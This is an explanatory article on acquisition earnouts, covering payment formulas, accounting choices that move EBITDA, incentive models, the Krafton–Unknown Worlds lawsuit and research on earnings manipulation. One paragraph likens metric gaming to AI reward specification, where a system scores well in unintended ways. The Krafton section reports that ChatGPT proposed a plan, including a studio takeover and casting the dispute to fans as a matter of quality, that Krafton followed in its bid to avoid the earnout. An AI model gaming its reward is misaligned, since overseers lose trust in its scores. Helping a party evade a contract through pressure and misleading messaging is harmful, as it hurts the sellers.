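# Earnouts, accounting definitions and AI reward specifications: how parties optimize against a negotiated metric

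## What is an earnout, and why pay part of a price on an accounting number?

An earnout is a part of a company's purchase price that the buyer pays later, and only if the company meets a target that buyer and seller agreed on in advance. The target may be a financial figure, such as revenue in the two years after the sale, or an event, such as a regulator's approval of a drug. Earnouts appear mostly in sales of private companies, which have no share price that the parties could use to resolve a disagreement about value. Whoever runs the company and keeps its books until the result is known usually has a stake in whether it meets the target.

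Earnouts appeared in 24% of acquisitions of private companies outside life sciences in 2025, up from 17% in 2014 to 2022, according to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026). Among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, the share was 78%. Earnouts were included in 30% of deals worth $50 million or less and 6% of those above $750 million. The recent figures come from more than 2,300 acquisitions (Wallen, *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study*, 2026), all of which SRS Acquiom worked on. The firm represents selling shareholders in mergers and acquisitions (M&A), and sellers with money still to collect have more reason to hire such a firm, so 24% may be somewhat high. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), a law firm's survey of other deals, found earnouts in 19%, up from 13% a year earlier.

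### A small deal

Suppose a couple own a company that makes water-testing kits. They expect its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) to be $3 million next year, because two large utilities have asked for samples. A buyer who has heard similar forecasts before expects $2 million. Both sides value such companies at five times EBITDA, so the sellers want $15 million and the buyer offers $10 million.

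Splitting the difference would leave each side trading at a price it thinks is wrong by $2.5 million. Instead, the buyer pays $10 million at closing, the day the company changes hands, and promises five dollars for every dollar of next year's EBITDA above $2 million, with the extra payment capped at $5 million. The sellers receive a total of $15 million if their forecast is correct and $10 million if the buyer's is, so both sides can sign without agreeing on a forecast.

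The disagreement remains. Bloomberg Law's *Problems with M&A Earnouts* (2020) points out that an earnout only postpones the valuation until someone tests the conditions.

### Why real deals include earnouts

Investors give much the same reasons for using earnouts. *Earnouts in M&A* (2026), by the economic consultancy CRA, cites a survey of people at private equity firms, investment banks and corporate acquirers. Of those surveyed, 92% rated bridging a valuation gap an important or very important motive, and 81.6% said the same of protection against overpaying.

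*Earnouts: A study of financial contracting in acquisition agreements* (Cain, Denis and Denis, 2011) examines the earnout contracts in 990 acquisitions completed between 1994 and 2003. Almost all the companies sold were private firms or subsidiaries of public ones. Allee, Hamm and Wangerin summarize its main finding in *Have Accounting Standards Affected Deal Structures in Mergers and Acquisitions?* (2011): earnouts made up more of the price when the company was harder to value. Of the earnouts, 32.1% depended on cash flow, 31.5% on sales and 12.2% on a non-financial measure.

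Dahlen's (2024) review of 64 papers, *Earnouts in mergers and acquisitions*, adds that the parties in Cain, Denis and Denis's sample favored sales as the measure when uncertainty was high. Earnouts ran longer in industries that spend heavily on research, as Cain, Denis and Denis had predicted, but shorter in industries with volatile share prices, where they had predicted longer ones. Uncertainty seems to explain the size of an earnout better than its duration.

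The uncertainty behind an earnout may be the buyer's alone, or both sides may share it. If the seller knows something good about the company that the buyer cannot check, accepting an earnout makes the seller's claim more credible, since an owner who knew the company was weak would hold out for cash. Quinn (2013), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, tried to separate these explanations using a new accounting rule that made buyers publish estimates of what they expected to pay. If sellers had been signaling good news, buyers should have raised their estimates after closing, as they confirmed it. Instead, the average estimate fell from 70% of the earnout's nominal value to just under 55% over eight quarters. Quinn concludes that shared uncertainty is the better explanation.

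That test has a weakness. The buyer makes the estimate and controls the company and, under the rule that Allee and colleagues describe, books a gain whenever the estimate falls. Some of the decline could come from the buyer's conduct or bookkeeping, and not from disappointing companies. The rule also changed who wanted earnouts. Public companies, which have strong reasons to report predictable earnings, used them in 7.23% of acquisitions before the rule and 5.83% after it. Private buyers showed no significant change. (These shares are far below SRS Acquiom's. Dahlen thinks academic samples understate the use of earnouts because they lean toward public transactions.)

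*Economic Determinants and Information Environment Effects of Earnouts* (Cadman, Carrizosa and Faurel, 2014) finds signs that buyers also use earnouts to keep the seller's managers in their jobs. An earnout also lets a buyer who is short of money delay part of the payment, though researchers disagree about how much this motive matters.

### The parts of an earnout

Any earnout has to settle seven things.

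| Part | What the parties must agree | In the water-testing deal |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Which number or event counts | EBITDA |
| Period | When it counts | The first year after closing |
| Threshold | The value at which payment begins | $2 million |
| Formula | How much the buyer then pays | Five times the excess, up to $5 million |
| Control | Who runs the business meanwhile | The buyer |
| Calculation | Who works out the number | The buyer's accountants |
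| Disputes | Who decides if the sides disagree | An independent accountant |

Practice differs on nearly all of them. In SRS Acquiom's *2025 M&A Deal Terms Study* (2025), more than 60% of the earnouts in 2024 deals outside life sciences used revenue, and fewer than a quarter used earnings or EBITDA. European parties seem to prefer profit. Dealsuite's *M&A Deal Terms Report 2025 European Market* (2025) reports that 69% of mid-sized deals with earnouts used EBITDA or EBIT, which, unlike EBITDA, subtracts depreciation and amortization. The median earnout in SRS Acquiom's 2024 American sample lasted 24 months. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) reports that the median earnout in 2025 could add 34% to what the buyer paid at closing.

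An earnout payment can rise gradually with the metric or in steps. When Graham Corporation, an engineering company, bought Barber-Nichols for $70 million in 2021, it agreed to pay up to $14 million more on a sliding scale. According to Dahlen, it would pay nothing extra if EBITDA was below $8.75 million and the full amount at $11 million. The drug company Sanofi used steps when it bought Genzyme in 2011 for $74 a share plus up to $14 later. According to Quinn, Sanofi would pay $1 if production targets were met for two existing drugs, $1 if a new one, Lemtrada, won final US approval, and the other $12 in four payments tied to sales thresholds between $400 million and $2.8 billion.

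Sellers get their weakest terms on control of the business after the sale. Only 3% of the 2024 earnouts in SRS Acquiom's sample required the buyer to run the business as the seller had, and 5% required the buyer to maximize the payment. Buyers made a narrower promise in 90% of the earnouts, agreeing not to act with the primary purpose of harming the earnout.

### One year, two EBITDAs

The water-testing company's first year under its new owner suggests that the metric isn't the firmest part of the deal, though it looks that way because it is a number.

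Revenue is the value of what the company sold during the year, whether or not customers have paid yet. EBITDA is what remains after subtracting the costs of running the business, but before subtracting interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is used, and amortization does the same for assets such as patents. Buyers like EBITDA because it leaves out costs that depend on how the last owner financed the company.

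In the United States, companies keep their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which often permit more than one treatment of the same item. Inventory is a standard example. Suppose the price of the company's materials rose during the year. When the company sells a kit, GAAP allows it to count the cost of either its oldest or its newest materials first.

| $ million | Oldest costs first | Newest costs first |
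|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Cost of kits sold | −6.0 | −6.5 |
| Warranty repairs (estimate) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wages, rent and other running costs | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Moving the factory | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **EBITDA** | **2.3** | **1.8** |
| Depreciation and amortization | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Interest | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Taxes, at 20% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Net income** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

The sellers negotiated an add-back for the cost of the factory move, on the reasoning that the move will not happen again. An add-back is a cost that the parties agree to put back into earnings when they calculate EBITDA. This one raises EBITDA to $2.5 million in the first column and $2.0 million in the second, so the sellers collect $2.5 million under one method and nothing under the other. Under both methods, the company sold the same kits to the same customers and paid its suppliers the same amount.

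This can happen without anyone cheating. The buyer may count newest costs first in all its other businesses and have switched this one to match. A clause requiring EBITDA "in accordance with GAAP" would not help, because GAAP allows the accounting in both columns and does not define EBITDA.

The warranty line depends even more on judgment. It is an accrual, an entry that records a cost or a sale in the period it belongs to rather than when cash moves. The company has not made most of those repairs yet, so its accountants have estimated what this year's kits will cost to fix. They might just as honestly have estimated $0.5 million as $0.3 million. In the first column, that change alone would cost the sellers $1 million.

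The buyer can usually influence the number, since it owns the company and keeps the accounts. According to CRA, sellers typically complain that the buyer spent on marketing sooner, recorded revenue later, raised reserves, or charged the acquired business for a share of head-office costs. Sellers who stay on as managers can also influence the number, and they want it to be higher. The law professor Albert Choi observes in *Information Challenges and the Use of Earnouts in Mergers and Acquisitions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that a seller in effective control has reason to maximize the chance of collecting the earnout rather than the long-term value of the combined company. Choi expects the opposite incentive when the buyer is in control.

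### Other money that hangs on a defined number

Most deals also contain a purchase price adjustment, which is easy to confuse with an earnout. It corrects the price for the state of the company's finances at closing. The parties agree a price on the assumption that the company will come with, say, $1 million of working capital (roughly, stock and unpaid customer bills less what it owes suppliers). Some weeks after closing, accountants establish the true figure, and one side pays the other the difference. Unlike this adjustment, which depends on the company's finances on a single past date, an earnout depends on future results that somebody can still influence.

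The measurement problem is the same, though, and drafters have responded by writing out a calculation method for the particular deal. Fasken reports that well over 90% of deals have such an adjustment, and that these deal-specific methods are now more common than the former leader, GAAP as the company had previously applied it, by 39% to 32%.

Loan agreements also rely on accounting numbers. A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement, often to keep an accounting ratio within a limit. If the water-testing company owes a bank $8 million and has promised to keep its debt below four times EBITDA, the ratio is 3.5 using the first column of the table and 4.4 using the second. In the second case, the bank may be entitled to demand repayment. The borrower therefore wants EBITDA to be high, and it also produces the figures.

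A manager with a bonus target is in the same position. If the head of the company is promised $100,000 for bringing EBITDA to $2.2 million, before any add-backs, the choice between old and new materials also decides whether that bonus is paid. Earnouts, price adjustments, covenants and bonuses all attach money or a right to a defined number, and in each case someone with an interest in the number helps to produce it.

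### What the contract leaves open

The sellers could have written "oldest costs first" into the agreement, as well-advised sellers do. But they would also need terms for warranty estimates, head-office charges, and what happens if the buyer merges the sales team with its own, drops the cheaper kit, or loses three months' production to a flood. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what must happen in every circumstance that matters. Practically every contract of any length is incomplete, mainly because people cannot foresee everything and bargaining over unlikely events takes time and can sour a deal. Some of what matters, such as how hard a sales manager tried, is also difficult to prove to a judge afterward. Whoever controls the business decides what the contract leaves open.

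Designers of AI systems must also define success in advance when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behavior during training. A system can then score well in ways they did not foresee and would not have wanted.

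## How does the payment formula reward moving the number?

The payment formula determines much of what a party gains by working to influence a metric. Two earnouts with the same maximum payment can therefore give the buyer and seller very different incentives to interfere with it.

### What one more dollar is worth

In the water-testing deal, the sellers receive five dollars for each dollar of EBITDA between $2 million and the cap at $3 million. The parties could instead have left out the cap or agreed on a fixed sum, say $2.5 million if EBITDA reached $2.5 million and nothing otherwise. The table shows how much one more dollar of EBITDA would add to the sellers' payment under each formula.

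| EBITDA before the extra dollar | Fixed sum at $2.5 million | Proportional above $2 million, no cap | Proportional above $2 million, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2,499,999 | $2,500,000 | $5 | $5 |
| $2,700,000 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $3,200,000 | $0 | $5 | $0 |

The buyer keeps each extra dollar of earnings but also pays the sellers any earnout it triggers. If the earnout pays $5 per extra dollar of earnings, that dollar leaves the buyer $4 worse off. If earnings are one dollar short of a target that triggers a fixed $2.5 million payment, earning that dollar leaves the buyer $2,499,999 worse off.

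A buyer might still sensibly agree to pay $5 for each extra dollar of profit, because at the valuation both sides use, a dollar that comes in every year adds about $5 to the company's value. But under the formula, the buyer owes the same $5 for a dollar that comes in only once. Suppose the company has an order ready in December that will bring $100,000 of profit. If the buyer waits until January to ship it, the buyer still gets the $100,000 and owes the sellers $500,000 less. Sellers who still run the company have a similar incentive to ship January's orders in December, since that increases what they are owed.

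If the metric is revenue, the buyer can be worse off, because it has to cover the cost of each sale as well as the earnout. A buyer that makes 30 cents of profit on an extra dollar of sales loses money on that sale if the earnout rate is above 30 cents per dollar.

When the payment is a fixed sum for reaching a threshold, sellers gain most from raising the result when it is likely to fall close to that threshold. Early in the year nobody knows how close it will be, so the value of an extra dollar depends on the chance that it will decide whether the sellers are paid. Suppose the forecast is $2.4 million and forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300,000. An extra dollar then raises the chance of reaching $2.5 million by a little over one in a million and is worth about $3 to the sellers. With a forecast of $1.6 million it would be worth 4 cents. By December,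 with a forecast of $2.45 million and a standard deviation of only $50,000, it is worth about $12. This is why researchers look for bunching, an excess of results just on the favorable side of a threshold.

Thresholds and caps also make it profitable to move earnings between years. Suppose the earnout ran for two years, with a $2 million threshold in each, and the company was heading for EBITDA of $1.8 million and then $2.6 million. The sellers would collect $3 million, all for the second year. If they could push $300,000 of profit from the first year into the second, they would collect $4.5 million, though the company's total earnings would still be $4.4 million. Sellers who had already passed the cap would also want to hold sales back for the following year. Paying one rate on every dollar, with no threshold or cap, removes this reason to shift earnings, but sellers would still gain by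 inflating them.

### Effort and distortion

A small model separates the two ways of raising a number. An agent, such as a seller who stays on as manager, chooses an amount of real effort *e* and an amount of distortion *d*. Each unit of either raises the metric by one. The agent is paid *b* per unit of the metric, or *b*(*e* + *d*) in total, and bears a cost of *e*²/2 for the effort and *kd*²/2 for the distortion. The parameter *k* sets how costly distortion is, and it might be high if careful auditors check the accounts and low if changing one warranty estimate is enough.

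Because the costs grow with the square of effort and distortion, each further unit costs the agent more than the last, and the agent stops when the next unit would cost more than the *b* it pays. The next unit of effort costs *e* and the next unit of distortion costs *kd*, so the agent chooses *e* = *b* and *d* = *b*/*k*. Any payment that produces effort therefore also produces some distortion.

Now suppose that a unit of real effort is worth $1 to the business and a unit of distortion is worth nothing. The pay itself only moves money from one side to the other. What the two sides gain together is the value of the effort minus both costs:

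*e* − *e*²/2 − *kd*²/2 = *b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*)

This is largest when 1 − *b* − *b*/*k* = 0, which gives *b* = *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Cost of distortion, *k* | Best rate, *b* | Effort | Distortion | Metric | Joint gain at the best rate | Joint gain if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −1.5 |

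Incentives should be weaker when the metric is easier to distort. Paying the full value of each unit does little harm when distortion is hard, but when it is easy, the same rate leaves the two sides worse off than no incentive would. Someone who saw only the metric could not tell these businesses apart, because it is 1.0 in every row, even though real effort supplies 80% of it in the top row and 20% in the bottom one.

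The model resembles two well-known ones but is simpler. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an agent who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for a measured task draws attention away from the rest. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one task well. Their model assumes that the agent has limited attention and dislikes risk, but weak incentives can be best in the simpler model without either assumption.

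George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) addresses distortion more directly. Baker found that a measure's suitability as a basis for pay depends on whether the agent's own actions move the measure and the value of the business together, and that it isn't enough for the two to rise and fall together. EBITDA may follow a company's health closely for years while nobody's pay depends on it, then work poorly in an earnout because the manager can find ways to raise EBITDA without raising the company's value. The weaker the link between an action's effect on the measure and its effect on value, the lower the best rate. The formula *k*/(*k* + 1) is one instance of this.

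Earnouts fit such models awkwardly because the parties usually choose the rate to settle a disagreement about price, and its effect on incentives is a by-product. Suppose that a unit of real effort at the water-testing company brings lasting earnings worth five dollars. The best rate in the model is then 5*k*/(*k* + 1), which is 4 when *k* is 4 and only 1 when *k* is 0.25. A rate of 5 would be best only if distortion were impossible.

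The other difficulty is that the buyer, who usually controls the business, wants the metric to be low. Suppose the buyer keeps the value of real effort, pays *b* for each unit of the metric, and can push the metric down by *d* at the same cost as before. It then chooses effort of 1 − *b* and downward distortion of *b*/*k*. If *b* is 0.5, the buyer works half as hard at the business as it would without an earnout. If *b* is 1, it has no reason to work at the business, and above 1 it gains by making the business do worse, at least while the earnout lasts.

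### Krafton's $3.12

In October 2021 Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, agreed to buy Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million at closing and up to $250 million later. The sellers eventually sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, and the judge's opinion, Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, sets out the formula for the later payment. Krafton owed $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, measured over its best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025. The sellers could extend the end date to June 2026.

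The payment reaches $250 million when revenue reaches about $149.9 million. The two forecast rows in the next table show revenue calculated backward from payments that Krafton's finance team predicted in May 2025.

| Revenue over four quarters ($ million) | Earnout ($ million) | Revenue minus earnout ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 69.8 (threshold) | 0 | 69.8 |
| 100.0 | 94.2 | 5.8 |
| 131.3 (base forecast) | 191.8 | −60.5 |
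| 147.4 (best-case forecast) | 242.2 | −94.8 |
| 149.9 (cap) | 250.0 | −100.1 |
| 200.0 | 250.0 | −50.0 |
| 319.8 | 250.0 | 69.8 |

Between the threshold and the cap, each extra dollar of revenue left Krafton at least $2.12 worse off, even if the studio spent nothing to earn it. Above the cap, Krafton kept every extra dollar. But counting only that year's revenue, the studio would have had to take in about $320 million before Krafton was as well off as at the threshold.

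The table leaves out the sales a successful game continues to make after the earnout period ends. Those sales would have reduced the loss. They also made delay attractive, because a game released after the period could bring Krafton most of the same revenue without an earnout.

An expert witness, Ryan Bubb, testified that Krafton had an economic incentive to depress revenue by delaying releases, and that the sellers' main protection was their control rights under the contract. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in "operational control", including control over when games came out, for as long as any one of them still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract limited to felonies, gross misconduct, intentional fraud or dishonesty, and wrongful disclosure of secrets. If one of the three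 resigned, $1 million was subtracted from the revenue that counted, which would have reduced the sellers' payment by about $3.1 million in the range where it rose with revenue.

### Project X

By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* in August as an early access game, an unfinished version that players buy and help improve. Krafton's finance team expected a successful release to trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Both figures lay on the slope, where each dollar of lost revenue would save Krafton $3.12 on the earnout. Another internal analysis put the studio's value to Krafton at about $93.5 million, less than half the expected earnout.

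Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and felt Krafton had overpaid. Kim feared looking like a "pushover" and asked Cleveland whether there was any need to rush the release. On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed the three for cause, and might also face a lawsuit.

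Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which replied that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, Kim formed an internal task force, Project X, to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. Kim also asked what to do if the negotiations failed. The resulting plan included locking down the studio's publishing rights on Steam, the main online store for its PC games, presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, and preparing materials for a legal defense. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It shut the studio out of Steam and posted a message on the studio's website that falsely described the founders as considering an invitation to lead the new game.

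On July 1 Krafton sent all three executives dismissal notices, citing only their plan to release the game prematurely. It replaced them on the studio's board, and the new board resolved that the game should not come out without a majority vote of its members.

Buyers seldom leave such a full record of their thinking. Kim admitted deleting some of the ChatGPT logs, but enough of the record survived in messages and other documents for the judge to quote it at length. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, warns that legal privilege may not protect such conversations. The record is also useful for studying incentives because the buyer's own messages connect the takeover to the payment, whereas a late release or a weak quarter usually has several possible explanations.

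### What the court decided

Krafton had some grounds for complaint. Some of its executives thought the game had too little content to release, though Krafton's own creative director favored releasing it that year. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on studio work, mostly on a possible *Subnautica* film, and McGuire had moved from programming to research on the social effects of games. By the trial, in November 2025, Krafton had stopped relying on the game's readiness to justify the dismissals. It argued instead that the founders had hidden that they were semi-retired and that the three executives had copied company data. Cleveland and McGuire alone had downloaded about 172,000 files.

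Will rejected both arguments on March 16, 2026. The only kind of cause at issue was an "intentional act of dishonesty", which required an aim to deceive. Krafton had known about and accepted the founders' smaller roles, and its finance staff had processed their pay cuts from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. Will called the downloads wrong, but found that the executives had downloaded the files to protect the studio's work during a takeover, kept them confidential and returned them.

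The judge reinstated Gill, with authority over the release, and ordered Krafton to restore access to Steam. Krafton could not use the studio's board to get around these orders. The founders did not get their jobs back, because one of the three was enough to exercise the control the contract promised. The judge also extended the earnout period by 258 days, one for each day between Gill's dismissal and the ruling, moving its end from December 31, 2025 to September 15, 2026. The sellers could still extend it by another six months. Without the extra time, Gill would have regained control of the release after much of its value to the sellers had gone.

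The breach concerned control of the studio and the definition of cause. Krafton had also promised not to take actions whose primary business purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout. Will left three questions for a second phase of the case: whether Krafton had broken that promise, whether its conduct had reduced the earnout, and what it might owe in damages.

The record also does not prove that the rate of 3.12 caused the takeover. Kim told Park that the issue wasn't money and that "it just feels awful to be taken advantage of". Someone who felt that way might have resented a fixed debt of $250 million just as much. The formula explains Krafton's tactics better than it explains Kim's anger, because postponing a game would not reduce a fixed debt.

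### The release and the settlement

*Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the two sides kept fighting over the early access launch after the ruling. The game came out on May 15, 2026 and sold four million copies in five days, according to *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026). Krafton's forecast a year earlier had assumed sales of about 1.67 million copies by the end of 2025.

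Revenue from the *Subnautica* games was 232.5 billion won in the first half of 2026, according to 문 (2026), in *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*. That is about $164 million at the exchange rate in Nam (2026), in *NC posts solid Q2 earnings, overseas sales surpass domestic*. It is above the $149.9 million at which the earnout reached its cap, though Krafton's published figure may differ from revenue as the contract defined it. Krafton made a net loss in the second quarter despite a large operating profit, partly because of the earnout.

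On July 1 Krafton announced a settlement without disclosing its terms. Zwiezen (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting in *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled*, writes that Krafton will pay the promised bonuses in three annual installments to all the studio's current employees, where previously only those there at the 2021 sale would have qualified. Gill stepped down again, this time by agreement. 楊 (2026) reports in *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕* that the settlement ended all the legal proceedings, so there will be no ruling on damages and no appeal.

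A damages ruling would have required an estimate of what the game would have earned if the studio had released it in August 2025. Its sales in May 2026 don't establish that amount, because the studio had nine more months to work on it.

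## Do buyers and sellers actually manipulate earnouts?

Krafton's internal messages show how one buyer reacted to an earnout it expected to owe. Researchers don't have such messages for most deals, so they study manipulation through payment records and published accounts. These sources give reason to suspect manipulation, mostly by buyers, but no reliable estimate of how common it is.

### How much sellers collect

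Sellers collect far less than an earnout's maximum. SRS Acquiom examined 100 sales of private companies with earnouts, all outside life sciences, that closed between 2021 and mid-2024. Buyers had paid something in 59% of the deals, but only 21% of the maximum dollars across all 100. When buyers paid anything, sellers typically received about half the maximum.

Timing may account for some of the shortfall. The 21% counts payments "to date", and a typical earnout lasts about two years, so buyers in the later deals could still owe money. Buyers also seem to have paid the smallest share of the largest earnouts. If all the earnouts had been the same size, paying half of the maximum on 59% of them would have come to about 30% of the total maximum rather than 21%.

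Even a final figure of 21% would not show that buyers cheated, because the maximum usually reflects the sellers' hopes. In the water-testing deal, the sellers get the full $5 million only if EBITDA reaches their own forecast of $3 million. Suppose the buyer's forecast of $2 million is right on average, results vary around it with a standard deviation of $500,000, and nobody interferes. Half of such earnouts would pay something, and together they would pay about 20% of the maximum. That is close to what SRS Acquiom found. But the payments would be the same if the buyer's forecast was too low, with EBITDA heading for an average of $2.5 million, and every buyer removed $500,000 of it.

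Deals for drug and medical device companies offer a rough comparison, because many of their milestones are events, such as a regulator's approval, that accounting choices can't affect. In SRS Acquiom's data on nearly 350 life sciences deals, buyers had paid 19% of the milestone dollars that had come due. A buyer can still make a drug miss its milestone by cutting the research budget, but drugs often fail for ordinary scientific reasons, so the payment rate could be low even if no buyer manipulated the outcome.

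### What buyers' accounts show

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Earnouts Create the Right Incentives?* (Coelho and Loureiro, 2023), a study of acquisitions completed between 1998 and 2017. The study found that buyers pushed their earnings down while an earnout was running, more through real earnings management (business decisions, such as when to spend or ship) than through accrual management (accounting estimates and timing). Buyers that manipulated earnings more tended to pay less in earnouts.

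*Do earnouts create the right incentives?* (2025), the version that the *Journal of Financial Research* accepted, makes the last point more strongly, stating that manipulation leads to lower payments. It also finds that buyers had the strongest incentive to lower earnings through business decisions when they paid mainly in cash. Perhaps a buyer that has just spent its cash is more anxious to avoid another payment. Or it might make unusual business decisions simply because it is short of money.

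Nobody can see manipulation directly in a set of published accounts. Researchers estimate what the accounts should look like and treat the difference as a sign of it. Feng, Tunyi and Tolikas (2026), in *M&A-Induced Shifts in Earnings Management*, describe the standard methods. For accruals, most researchers start from a version of the modified Jones model, which in simplified form is:

*accruals* = *a* + *b* × (*change in revenue* − *change in unpaid customer bills*) + *c* × (*property, plant and equipment*) + *remainder*

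Each amount is a share of the company's assets, and researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from companies in the same industry and year. The remainder is the company's "discretionary" accruals. If similar companies have accruals of 3% of assets and this one has −1%, the remainder is −4%, which suggests its managers chose estimates that lowered earnings.

To detect manipulation through business decisions, researchers use similar models to predict a company's operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending (advertising, research, selling and administration), mostly from its sales. Discretionary spending that is unusually low for a company's sales suggests that it is raising its earnings, and unusually high spending suggests that it is lowering them.

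A large remainder can have an innocent cause. A buyer who believes in the company it bought may spend heavily on advertising and research before the sales arrive. That lowers this year's EBITDA and the earnout, just as deliberate overspending would. This difficulty extends beyond earnouts. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) point out in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* that researchers agree little on how to interpret evidence of earnings management.

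### The acquired business inside the buyer's accounts

Coelho and Loureiro (2026) explain in *Do Earnouts Deafen Managers?* that an earnout normally depends on the results of the acquired business. But their finding about manipulation concerns the buyers' earnings, which include everything else the buyers own. The next table shows how several actions a buyer might take would affect the acquired business and how they would appear in the whole group's accounts.

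| What the buyer does | EBITDA of the acquired business | How the group's accounts look |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the business for a share of head-office costs | Falls | No change |
| Raises the business's estimate of warranty repairs | Falls | Downward accrual management |
| Overspends on the business's advertising | Falls | Downward real management |
| Cuts the business's sales staff | May rise, then falls as sales are lost | Upward real management |
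| Closes a duplicate office | Unchanged or rises | Upward real management |

The first row describes one of the sellers' most frequent complaints, but a study of group accounts would miss it because moving a cost from one part of a group to another leaves the total unchanged. Researchers could also misread the behavior in the fourth row. Coelho and Loureiro mention that a buyer may withhold resources from the acquired business to avoid paying an earnout, but a researcher using the standard measures would see low spending and conclude that the buyer was trying to raise its earnings.

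Manipulation can also be hard to identify because it is small relative to the buyer's assets. Suppose a buyer with $200 million of assets reduces the water-testing company's EBITDA by $500,000. It could save $2.5 million on the earnout, but the change is only 0.25% of its assets. Among the listed American acquirers that Feng and colleagues studied, discretionary accruals averaged almost 10% of assets in absolute value. With enough deals, a researcher can detect a small average shift despite that variation. But any other small difference between buyers who use earnouts and buyers who don't could produce the same shift.

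*The role of earnouts in mergers and acquisitions* (Coelho, 2025) found that buyers used earnouts less when their chief executives' pay was more sensitive to performance or gave them more reason to take risks. Executives who gain less from good results may be less concerned about a weak year, whether or not the company owes an earnout.

One way to deal with this is to compare buyers with themselves. In their 2026 paper on whether earnouts help deals to close, Coelho and Loureiro repeated their tests on buyers that had made acquisitions both with and without earnouts. This controls for lasting differences between buyers, but not for differences between deals. The same buyer may ask for an earnout only when it has doubts about the company for sale, and such companies may later perform worse for reasons the buyer foresaw.

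The link between manipulation and lower payments has a similar weakness. If the water-testing company lost both of its large customers in March, the earnout would pay nothing. The company couldn't cut staff and offices immediately, so its spending would look high for its sales. A researcher would see no payment and what looks like downward earnings management, although the lost customers caused both.

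Selection could also make buyers look better than they are. Sellers can read a listed buyer's past accounts before they agree to an earnout. The chapter "Should I trust you?" in *Essays on earnout agreements in M&As* (Viarengo, 2015) is about the relevance of earnings quality in these deals. If sellers turn down earnouts from buyers with a record of manipulating their results, the buyers left in the sample are more trustworthy than average, and their conduct would understate how much a less reputable buyer would manipulate results under the same contract.

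### Acquirers in general

Feng and colleagues' study applies the same kinds of measure to acquisitions of all sorts. It covers 3,353 acquirers listed in the United States from 1987 to 2018, for up to five years on each side of a deal. The average size of discretionary accruals fell from 11.5% of assets before the deal to 8.4% after it. Real earnings management rose in the direction that increases earnings, with one index, which combines production costs and discretionary spending, going from −0.027 to 0.019.

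The shift was larger in companies that more analysts had begun to follow. Feng and colleagues think closer scrutiny pushes managers away from accounting choices and toward business decisions, which outsiders find harder to challenge. An auditor may well question a warranty estimate but will rarely ask whether the company needed another salesperson. The same reasoning could explain why buyers with earnouts in Coelho and Loureiro's study relied more on business decisions than on accruals.

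The two studies find earnings shifts in opposite directions. If acquirers usually look as though they are raising their earnings, then a downward shift among buyers with earnouts is probably not a general effect of acquisitions. This supports Coelho and Loureiro's interpretation, but the shift could also have an innocent explanation. Companies often merge to cut duplicate costs, and measures of real earnings management count lower spending as upward management. A buyer that owes an earnout may postpone those cuts and run the new business separately so that accountants can still measure its results. The buyer's earnings would then look low compared with those of other acquirers, even if it wasn't trying to reduce the payment. Feng and colleagues do not analyze deals with earnouts separately, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

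They also found more upward real earnings management when investors had reacted badly to the announcement of a deal, which suggests that managers felt pressure to justify the purchase. A buyer with an earnout therefore wants its shareholders to see a successful acquisition and the sellers to see a missed target. Moving costs onto the acquired business helps with both, because it lowers the earnout without lowering the group's profit. It is also the tactic published accounts are least likely to reveal.

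### The estimates buyers publish

If buyers often decided after closing to hold an acquired business back, their published estimates of what they expect to pay should fall. Later estimates were lower on average than those at closing, but Quinn found that the difference was not statistically significant. This is only mild evidence against widespread interference, because a buyer that planned from the start to avoid paying could have published a low estimate at closing.

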